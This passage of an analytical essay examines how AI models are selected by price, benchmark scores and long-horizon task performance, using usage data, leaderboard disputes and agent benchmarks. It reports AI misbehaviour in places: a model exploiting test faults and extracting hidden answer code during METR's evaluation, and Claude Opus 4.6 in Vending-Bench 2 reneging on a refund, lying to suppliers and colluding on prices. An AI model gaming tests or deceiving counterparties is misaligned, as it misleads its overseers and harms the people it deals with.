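Price elasticity measures how strongly use responds to price. Here it is the log change in tokens divided by the log change in price. A price cut leaves spending unchanged if the elasticity is −1 and raises it if the elasticity is more negative than that. The elasticities are approximate because the full discounts applied only from the fourth day.

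The two models' combined share of tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, which multiplied their odds by 12. The midpoints of the two averaging periods are 19 days apart, so the growth rate was about 4 a month, nearly ten times the 0.42 for the most successful models of late 2025. The two models took about three-quarters of the gain from other companies' models. This is the fastest selection on a known trait in the usage data described so far, and few customers can have had time to learn anything about the models' long-run results.

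A price cut causes a single jump in market share, and rivals can match it within days. A lead in ability lasts longer because rivals have to train a model to catch up.

Of more than 100,000 customers who used Luna or Terra during the offer, 32% used them again in the six days after it ended. The list-price cuts were still in effect then, with Luna costing 80% less than at launch, so this doesn't show that customers would have returned at the original prices.

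### Why cheap models win so much of the volume

Price matters more to people who run agents than to people who chat with a model, because agents use far more tokens. In October 2026, the average agent conversation on OpenRouter had 112 turns, compared with 6 for the average human conversation. Multiplying the number of turns by the average request size gives about 9.7 million tokens for the agent conversation and 21,000 for the human one. At average prices in early November, the agent conversation cost about $1.16 and the human one less than one cent. Using a model ten times as expensive would add more than $10 to the cost of the agent conversation and about eight cents to the cost of the human one.

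Most of an agent's tokens come from resending its earlier context. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 new tokens. That makes 100,000 new tokens, but the model has processed

$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 5.05\ \text{million tokens}$$

Twice as many steps would mean about four times as many tokens. Rereading turns a difference of a few cents between two models into one large enough to show up in a company's accounts, although the ratio between their prices stays the same. It also makes the discount for cached text important. On OpenRouter, new input costs nearly 8 times as much as cached input on average, and output costs 28 times as much. A model with a low list price can therefore be expensive to use if its host caches poorly.

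Most work also doesn't need the best model. In December 2025 the top model scored above 0.7 on the index that Demirer and colleagues used, but 90% of tokens on OpenRouter came from models at about 0.6 or below. The average score was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. A year later, the top three models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* were all open-weight models labeled "Flash", a name developers give to their fast, cheap versions.

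### How large a model it pays to train

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model the developer's side of this trade. A developer chooses the number of parameters $n$, the number of training tokens $d$ and the number of tokens to sell $t$. Its profit is

$$\pi = t\,\big(\omega f(q) - \delta t\big) - \frac{2nt}{E} - \frac{6nd}{E}$$

The first term is revenue. The price per token rises with the model's quality $q$ and falls as the developer sells more, and $\omega$ and $\delta$ are constants. The other terms are the costs of running and training the model, where $E$ is the amount of computing a dollar buys. Quality grows roughly as the 0.3 power of model size if the training data grow in proportion. Doubling both $n$ and $d$ therefore raises quality by about 23%, but doubles the computing needed per token sold and quadruples the computing needed for training.

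The function $f$ comes from assuming that each buyer pays only for a model that meets their minimum quality, so a better model attracts buyers with higher minimums. If $f$ is the logarithm of quality, the most profitable size grows roughly in proportion to $E$. The running cost per token, $2n/E$, then stays about the same, because the developer uses better hardware to build a larger model rather than to sell cheaper tokens.

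With that choice of $f$, developers currently spend more on training than would be most profitable. In the model, their spending maximizes profit only if buyers' willingness to pay rises almost in proportion to quality. Either buyers value extra quality that highly, or developers are overspending or aiming at something other than near-term profit.

The theory omits the two factors that matter most for selection by price. It assumes a monopoly, so no rival can undercut the developer. It also assumes that extra training data are useless without extra parameters. In practice, many developers train small models on far more text than this rule allows, because they pay for training once and a smaller model costs less to run for every token they sell. The idea of a minimum quality still applies in a competitive market. Once two rival models both exceed a buyer's minimum, that buyer won't pay more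 for further quality and chooses the cheaper model.

### What a cheaper model may lose

Developers can also cut running costs by distilling a large model into a small one or by storing each parameter less precisely. For example, a model stored at 4 bits per parameter needs a quarter of the memory it would need at 16.

Gundlach and colleagues provide indirect evidence of what buyers give up when they choose cheaper models. They tracked the best score achieved below a fixed cost per benchmark run. On AIME and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software faults, models under a tight budget improved about as fast as the rest. On GPQA-Diamond they levelled off, and roughly half of the measured progress there coincided with higher spending. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks improved mathematics and coding without making the models costlier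 to run, while science questions draw more on stored knowledge, which a small model has less room for. The coding result rests on only 21 price records. The comparison also covers cheap models in general, so it can't separate the effects of size, distillation and numerical precision.

Small losses in accuracy can matter much more on long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step right 99.5% of the time and a compressed copy 99% of the time. If one wrong step ruins a 100-step task, the original finishes 61% of tasks and the copy 37%. A buyer would need to grade about 2,400 single steps from each version to tell them apart, but only 33 complete tasks from each. Real agents notice and repair some of their errors, which would narrow the gap in completion rates.

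Whether the copy saves money depends on the cost of a failure. For example, an attempt might cost $1.00 with the original and $0.50 with the copy.

| | Original | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Cost per finished task, if failures are obvious and harmless | $1.65 | $1.37 |
| Cost per finished task, if each failure costs $1 to find and repair | $2.30 | $3.10 |

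A buyer who doesn't notice failures sees only the first row. When work takes years to show results, no buyer can notice failures at the time of purchase, so competition on price would favour the copy even if its failures later proved ruinous.

### Hosts that sell the same model

A similar problem arises when buyers assume that every host of an open-weight model sells the same product. Hosts of the same model often charge very different prices. Demirer and colleagues found that the more expensive hosts tend to generate text faster, but speed explains only part of the price differences. Hosts can also save money by limiting how much text the model can take in or by running it at lower precision. A buyer can look up the text limit and time the responses, but needs repeated tests to detect any accuracy lost to lower precision.

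When a host cuts its price by 10%, the number of tokens it processes rises by about 12%, an elasticity of −1.11. OpenRouter's software makes some of the choices between hosts, based on price and other attributes. If neither the customer nor the software measures accuracy, a host gains business by secretly running the model at lower precision and using part of the savings to cut its price. The model's developer could then lose customers because of errors the host introduced, which makes market share a less reliable measure of the model's quality.

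### Buyers who don't choose the cheapest

Price differences haven't driven expensive models out of the market. At the same benchmark score, open-weight models cost 87% less than closed ones in late 2025, yet closed models processed most of the tokens. Closed models may be better in ways that benchmarks don't measure, or buyers may be paying for support, privacy or a familiar name.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models, finds that the typical closed model costs 5.6 times as much as the typical open one, with no clear change in the gap since 2023. The comparison doesn't adjust for the models' ability, and given the margin of error, the gap could have grown by as much as 86% a year.

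Even so, the price gap was already large in late 2025, when open-weight models were losing share. OpenRouter says they surged later because they had become good enough to work as agents. That fits the idea of a minimum quality, since the models won little of this work, despite their low prices, until they could do it.

Buyers can also spend their savings on better models. During 2025 the average input price on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million tokens, while the token-weighted median score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44. The cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. List prices for top models have also risen. Tunguz reports in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, twice the price of Opus 5. At the low end, Willison's comparison lists Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6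 Luna at the same price, $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Rivals that charge identical prices probably expect customers to leave over a small difference.

By autumn 2026 many customers were keeping the savings from lower prices. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid token use rose 39% over four weeks while spending stayed flat. OpenRouter's elasticity measure, quoted there without its minus sign, fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. The earlier figure probably reflects new uses more than price, because open-weight models were improving and agents were spreading at the same time. Demirer and colleagues expect total use to respond less to price than the −1.11 they measured between hosts, because changing hosts is easier than finding new work for AI. For selection, though, the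 response between rivals matters more than the response of the whole market, because a price cut can redistribute customers even if total use hardly changes.

### Where price decides

Buyers will probably choose mainly on price when several models meet their minimum standard, the volume is large, and someone can easily check a sample of the results. Translation, document sorting and routine steps in an agent's work fit this description. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) recommends Luna for classification, customer service and routine implementation tasks. Selection in these uses still favours competence up to the minimum, unlike in the simulated market that charged agents for tokens but not for wrong answers.

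Price matters less for difficult programming, where a failed attempt wastes a developer's time and only a few models may be good enough. Buyers with this kind of work help explain why closed models still receive most of the spending while processing a minority of the tokens.

High stakes don't guarantee buyers will pay for quality, however. In late 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for help with search-engine rankings and $0.16 for legal work, slightly less than for translation. Much of the legal work may have been simple, such as extracting dates from contracts. But a website's owner can see its search ranking change within weeks, while a badly drafted clause may do no harm until a dispute years later. If buyers choose cheap models for such clauses because the drafts all look equally good, they are choosing by price where long-run quality matters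 most.

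## Selection by benchmark scores

Buyers who want the cheapest model that is good enough need a way to tell which models qualify. Benchmark scores are often the first evidence they see, because developers publish them on the day of release.

### How a score feeds into the next model

When Meta launched its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced that a version of it had scored 1417 in LMArena's user votes. Journalists repeat such figures, customers use them to decide which models to try, and managers and investors treat them as signs of progress. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) compares scores to résumés and leaderboards to performance reviews.

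The score then influences what the developer builds and releases. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer usually has several candidate models with different strengths, and that a clear lead on a leaderboard can settle which one it releases. Developers can also study the test's questions to decide which kinds of training data the next model needs.

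The effect of a higher score on demand is less clear. Among 152 models on OpenRouter in December 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that each extra point on a 100-point index of benchmark scores was associated with a 3.9% higher price, and ten extra points with a price about 48% higher. But the score alone explained only a tenth of the variation in log prices, and the prices sellers charge are only indirect evidence of what buyers want.

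Some users discount the scores. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, who deeply distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide. They relied mainly on colleagues' advice to choose a model. Eight researchers can't represent the whole market, but if companies behave similarly, a good score more often leads them to try a model than to keep using it.

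### Higher scores without better work

The simplest way for a benchmark score to mislead is contamination, in which test answers leak into a model's training data. Many benchmarks and their answers are on public websites from which developers collect training text. A model can then reproduce an answer that it couldn't have worked out. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) notes that this can happen without anyone intending it.

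Developers can also train on tasks that resemble the test. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of one small base model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples drawn from LMArena. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Training examples from LMArena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
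|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Similarly, the teacher in Holmström and Milgrom's example neglects whatever the exam leaves out. Such training is hard to distinguish from training on leaked test questions, because people ask the same things again. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they collected from LMArena in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

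Luck can raise a score too, if a developer tests many variants and publishes only the best result. Suppose $N$ variants are equally good, with a true score of $\mu$, and each measured score has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected best score is

$$\mathrm{E}[\text{best}] = \mu + c_N\,\sigma$$

where $c_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve. The table shows how many points this adds on LMArena's scale, on which a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of votes against it.

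| Variants tested | $c_N$ | Points gained if $\sigma$ = 11 | Points gained if $\sigma$ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

If the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Say their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the error is 11. The best of 27 should then score about 46 points above the average variant, of which 35 points reflect a real ability to win votes on LMArena and 11 are luck. Even if the scores contained no luck, a developer that tests 27 variants in a month would be selecting for those voters' tastes.

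The top score on a leaderboard is also inflated when each company submits only one model, because it is the highest of many noisy scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, re-ranked the 173 entries on each sample and measured how much the choice of tasks had raised the winner's score. They estimate that the 79.2% scored by the two tied leaders is 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

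This kind of luck slows selection more than it misdirects it. A successor doesn't inherit its predecessor's luck, so customers who switch to a lucky leader gain less than they would expect from the scores. Leaks and training on similar tasks do more damage over time, because the next model can inherit both the memorized answers and the training data.

### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased Meta models competing under anonymous names on LMArena (launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and now called Arena) in March 2025, shortly before the Llama 4 release. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate image leaderboard. Google had 10 anonymous models in the first three months of the year, and academic laboratories had none.

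A score of 1417 put Llama 4 Maverick in second place on LMArena. The score came from what Meta had described as an "experimental chat version", which differed from the downloadable weights. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, the experimental version dropped to fifth when LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, and the downloadable version ranked 32nd. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of 101 at its release on a composite of many benchmarks.

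LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (interview reported in The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

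The high score doesn't seem to have helped Meta much. Meta was one of several smaller developers that each had between 1% and 10% of OpenRouter's tokens throughout 2025. *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'* (Small, 2026) reports that LeCun also said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically sidelined" the whole generative AI group after the release. The correction came quickly because anyone could download the model and see that its answers were worse than its rank suggested.

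*The Leaderboard Illusion* argues more broadly that LMArena's practices favour a few large companies. Many of its authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, as they acknowledge. To test the effect of private variants, they entered one of Cohere's models twice under different names. The identical copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

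LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, as one would expect from chance. It says the rules on testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024 and apply to every developer. It estimates that choosing the best of 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. It also objects that a language model judged the ArenaHard experiment, so the results don't show how human voters would respond.

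LMArena is probably right about how much a developer gains by luck from testing several variants and publishing the best score. Singh and colleagues' simulation doesn't settle the question, because they give the gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, and they chose the spread of scores themselves. If the margins of error for Cohere's identical copies are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, so luck would have raised the best score among even 27 identical variants by only about 22 points. Fresh votes remove that gain, which a fixed benchmark can't do.

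But a variant that suits the voters keeps that advantage even in fresh votes. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena's operators call it "a positive thing" if testing helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences. Whether this is good depends on what the voters can judge, and the earlier analysis of LMArena's votes found that voters reward tables, length and a confident tone as well as ability.

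A high score on the site also brings a developer more data, which would help its next model score well. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all prompts and votes, compared with 30% for 83 open-weight models combined. One reason is that LMArena shows the leading models more often, which it says gives users a better experience.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several variants of an unreleased model. It now marks an unreleased model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after release. Developers must also confirm in writing that any model listed on the leaderboard before its public release will be identical to the public version. These rules would catch another case like Llama 4, where the model on the leaderboard differed from the one released,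 but they still let developers choose the variant that voters prefer.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests how well a model fixes software bugs, a skill that a computer can check. Each task gives the model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the project's code from before the repair. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. The fix must pass tests that failed on the old code and must not break anything that worked.

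The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many tasks with unfair tests or vague descriptions. OpenAI had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed by three experienced programmers and kept 500. It published those 500 in August 2024 as a more reliable measure of models' ability to work on software by themselves (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Scores on the new benchmark soon became standard in launch announcements.

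Eighteen months later OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six programmers examined each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. One accepted only solutions containing a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Other tests checked for extra repairs that weren't in the task description.

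About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed in this way. A model that repaired every fault but couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left much of the room for improvement in tasks where skill alone wasn't enough.

A model could supply the missing requirements from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, though some of the solutions may have been lucky guesses. One task didn't clearly ask for a parameter that its tests required, but GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's release notes in its written reasoning. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole rise in the top score over the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

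OpenAI also had GPT-5 test three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized material from the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original programmers' fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been exposed to in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

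By then the benchmark had been in use long enough to affect several generations of models, about five at Moonshot's pace of one every 100 days. It remained in use after OpenAI's withdrawal. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels it "Flawed" but still describes how Epoch runs it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. When it questioned models about Pro's tasks, it found that some had leaked there too, but fewer, and no model could recite a complete fix. SWE-bench also has multilingual and multimodal versions, which Xu and colleagues analysed alongside Pro in November 2026. OpenAI has put more weight on tests like GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. Some developers use their own tests, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but then the company selling the model also designs the test.

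### A population that lives or dies by its test scores

In April 2026 a simulation took the benchmark loop to its limit by letting nothing but test scores decide which models have descendants. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, represents each model as a set of "beliefs". Each belief is just a pair of numbers, a signal that raises or lowers the model's test score and a true value that measures its effect on the world. A belief counts as deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative. If $\rho$ is the correlation between signal and value, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

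$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

This gives 25% when the test is uninformative ($\rho$ = 0), 10% when $\rho$ is 0.8, and none when the test is perfect.

In each generation, every model takes the test, and its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to $e^{\beta F}$, where $F$ is its score and $\beta$ sets how strongly scores matter. The model's true value has no effect on this chance. Offspring copy their parent's beliefs. In some versions, a few beliefs then mutate, meaning the program replaces them with random ones.

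Without mutation, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 35% when $\rho$ was 0 and fell to zero as $\rho$ rose to 1. Average test scores were nearly the same at every level of $\rho$, so nobody could have told from the scores alone whether the population was doing good or harm. Stronger selection produced the outcome sooner but hardly changed it.

Eicher then drew the beliefs from three clusters. Benign and deceptive beliefs both had high signals, and neutral ones had low signals. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, 32% of the final ones were deceptive. Part of that increase may come from a change in how deceptive beliefs were counted, since the final figure also includes any belief from the other clusters with a positive signal and a negative value. But deceptive beliefs also spread because the test couldn't distinguish them from benign ones, so both kinds displaced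 neutral beliefs. When the deceptive cluster supplied 30% of the initial beliefs, the average model's true value was about zero.

Mutation made selection much more effective at raising scores. With strong selection, the average score rose from 0.70 to 0.96, but true value was slightly worse than under weak selection.

Eicher also tried changing the test as the population evolved. One version replaced weak questions with new ones, such as questions aimed at deceptive beliefs that had become common. Another gradually raised $\rho$. The third did both and added mutation. The table shows how the results of each version differed from those of an unchanged test.

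| Change | Test score | True value | Share of deceptive beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | no clear change | −0.060 | not reported |
| Rising $\rho$ | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) | −0.044 |
| Both, with mutation | no clear change | +0.122 | −0.087 |

New questions alone made things worse, while a test that tracked true value more closely helped somewhat. The combination worked best, perhaps because mutation supplied better beliefs for the improved test to select. Eicher didn't test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether the new questions contributed anything.

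The simulation can't show how often real benchmarks reward harmful traits, because Eicher chose $\rho$ and the clusters. It also assumes that premise 4 is false, since its models never lose customers over harmful beliefs. It is more useful as a warning about remedies. Developers can write new questions in weeks, but raising $\rho$ for ten-year plans requires finding out which answers lead to good results.

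### How well the defences hold up

One reasonable defence of benchmarks is that models that do well on one usually do well on others, so a high score reflects general ability as well as familiarity with the test. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) relies on a similar assumption when it estimates a model's capability from all the benchmarks except the one it is assessing. Because of this correlation, selecting for benchmark scores could also improve long-horizon work.

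But the correlation between benchmarks is weaker among the few leading models that buyers of the best models choose from. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of its general ability and a separate skill specific to that benchmark. If general ability has a variance of 9 across all models and each specific skill has a variance of 1, two benchmarks correlate at 9/10, or 0.9. The leading models are much closer in general ability. If its variance among them is only 1, the correlation falls to 1/2, and on average half of a leader's advantage on one benchmark is specific to that benchmark.

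Optimizing models for a single test can further weaken the link between their scores on it and their other abilities. ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with LMArena's, yet Singh and colleagues doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard without improving the model's general knowledge. Even if a test's scores correlate with other abilities among models that weren't trained for it, training for the test may not improve those abilities.

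Researchers also replace tests that have failed, as OpenAI did. The team behind the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open-weight models, replaced benchmarks that had become too easy. Replacement limits how long developers can select models that exploit one test's faults, and a model that only memorized old answers will do badly on the new test. But the new test usually has the same general form. If every successor to SWE-bench checks code as soon as it is written, scores will not reflect how easy the code is to maintain, however often the questions change.

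Private tests protect well against leaks, and live tests like LMArena also reduce the role of luck over time. Luck still affects private test scores because each test has a limited number of tasks. Xu and colleagues calculate that halving the expected overstatement in the winner's score takes about four times as many tasks. A developer can also train for a private test once it knows the general type of task, or choose among model variants if the test's owner reports their scores.

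These defences address much of the criticism that benchmark scores are meaningless, and they make it unlikely that a model with little real ability could stay on top for long. But fresh or secret questions don't by themselves help select for skills that no benchmark covers. Selection for those skills depends on how far general ability carries over to them. Calculating this for long-horizon work would require a measure of competence at such work to compare with benchmark scores. The closest available measures, such as the length of task a model can finish, cover work far shorter than a ten-year plan.

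## What long-horizon competence is, and whether it is rising

Discussions of "long" tasks often conflate three properties: a task may take many steps, its result may arrive late, or comparable results may be rare. The length of a task is a poor guide to how soon anyone can judge the result. A computer can grade a week of programming in a minute. Choosing which drug to develop might take one meeting, but nobody will know for ten years whether the choice was right.

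| Work | Steps | Wait for the result | Comparable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-long coding task with automatic tests | Hundreds | Minutes | As many as the developer pays for |
| Software design judged after two years | Few, for the design itself | Two years | Thousands of projects, no two quite alike |
| A company's strategy | Thousands, by many people | Several years | One per firm every few years |

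Small errors add up over many steps. In the earlier example, a 99% success rate per step gave 37% on a 100-step task. Late results also make a learner wait for the first one, and when results are rare, luck is hard to average out. A laboratory could run 5,000 coding tasks overnight, the number needed to tell a 52% success rate from 50%. If 500 firms a year adopted a strategy from one AI system, collecting that many results would take ten years, even if each firm learned its result immediately.

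The wait alone makes work long-horizon in the sense used here, but most of the evidence that long-horizon competence is rising concerns the number of steps.

### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task an agent should complete half the time, where length means how long a human expert needs. METR pays skilled programmers and security specialists to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. Each agent tries every task six times, and a program grades the results. METR then fits a curve, which can be written as

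$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long agents take, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. The long tasks METR has in mind are jobs like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault.

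OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 but warns that the figure is noisy. According to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have since grown about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

METR's original tasks became too short for the strongest models, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results from a set with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) puts the time horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, citing The Information, and finds that time horizons are still doubling every 3.6 months. The work-week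 figure is imprecise because the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

Cheating also makes the figures less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had run on the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

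### The same agents at work

Tasks in a company are messier than METR's, and success is harder to define. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often agents finish, without further help, the research tasks that OpenAI staff give them. In October 2026 they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. The first two rows below show the change since March for two groups of tasks, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The last two rows come from fitting METR's curve to those figures, using the geometric midpoint of each group's range of task lengths (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

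| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Length of task finished half the time | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Length of task finished 80% of the time | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents became much more likely to finish a long job but not much more dependable on short ones. The 80% figures are rough, because they come from extending the curve far below two hours. OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed over the period, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

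Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI at 80% success, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is a bit unfair to METR, because those longer horizons are predictions from a separate index of benchmark scores, not METR's own measurements. Some of the jobs staff delegate may also be impossible for anyone. Even so, these two problems alone can't easily explain a gap this large.

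Epoch AI got a similar result on a small scale. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the top two on Epoch's capability index, on Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### A simulated year in business

A business involves thousands of small decisions that depend on one another. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, simulated a vending machine business in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). Each agent started with $500 and had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. These tasks are easy on any given day, but a full run could use more than 20 million tokens.

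Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of about $2,200, against $844 for the one human who tried. Every model also broke down in some runs. In one, Claude decided that the business had failed, and when the fee kept being charged, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns didn't coincide with the model running out of room for earlier text, so a larger memory probably wouldn't have prevented them.

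Later models do much better. Vending-Bench 2 scores models on their bank balance after a simulated year. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported an average of about $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Some of Opus 4.6's methods were dishonest. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them, and agreed on prices with rivals in a version with several machines. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximize the balance, and the score did not count anything after that year, when a real shop might lose the customers it had cheated.

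Vending-Bench measures whether an agent can stay on course over many steps. Its simulated year takes far less than a year to run, so a developer could test one model after another and train on the results. The benchmark doesn't show that anyone can select for results that take a real year to appear.

Running a real shop is a closer test of long-horizon competence. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to people who asked, and lost money. By December, newer models had mostly eliminated the loss-making weeks, but they also had better tools and procedures, so the gain isn't all due to the models. Even in a real shop, most of the feedback was quick, since an operator can spot a below-cost sale the same day.

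### Code that somebody has to maintain

Software gives better evidence on results that appear late, because old versions of a project stay on record. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) follows about 800 open-source projects that adopted the Cursor code editor between January 2024 and March 2025. The study identifies adopters by the settings files that Cursor users add to a project. Its method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in these projects after adoption and subtracts the change over the same months in similar projects without Cursor. This removes trends that affected both groups, such as a general rise in open-source activity.

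In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30%, and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by about 41%. Both stayed high, and the extra warnings and complexity slowed later work.

Critics of market selection would predict this pattern, in which every buyer sees the benefit at once and the harm builds up afterwards. But the study covers much less than two years, and complexity is a proxy for how hard code will be to change. Part of the increase may reflect the larger amount of code. Projects that chose Cursor may also have differed from the others in ways that matching missed, such as being about to start a burst of work, and the models are old. Still, the study followed whole projects for months after they adopted Cursor,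 while METR's trial of programmers timed single tasks.

Two benchmarks from early 2026 try to measure software maintenance without a long wait. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) gives an agent a small program to write and then changes the requirements several times, so the agent must extend its own earlier code. A bad design in the first round makes the later rounds harder. None of the 11 models solved every stage of any of the 20 problems, and the best solved 17% of the stages. Complexity became more concentrated in a few functions in 80% of the runs, while quality stayed roughly level in human projects tracked for comparison. Asking agents for cleaner code improved the first version but didn't stop quality from declining in later ones.

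*SWE-CI* (2026) tests agents on 100 tasks drawn from the histories of real projects. Each task covers on average 233 days of development and 71 successive changes, which the agent has to work through without breaking code that already works. Most models broke something in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so this skill seems to be rising, though the results don't cover models released since.

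In both benchmarks the agent makes one change after another, without the waits that would normally separate them. Skipping the waits still exposes many design flaws, because they show up when someone next has to modify the design, however long that takes. It wouldn't reveal that customers had stopped wanting the product.

### Judgement that no program can check

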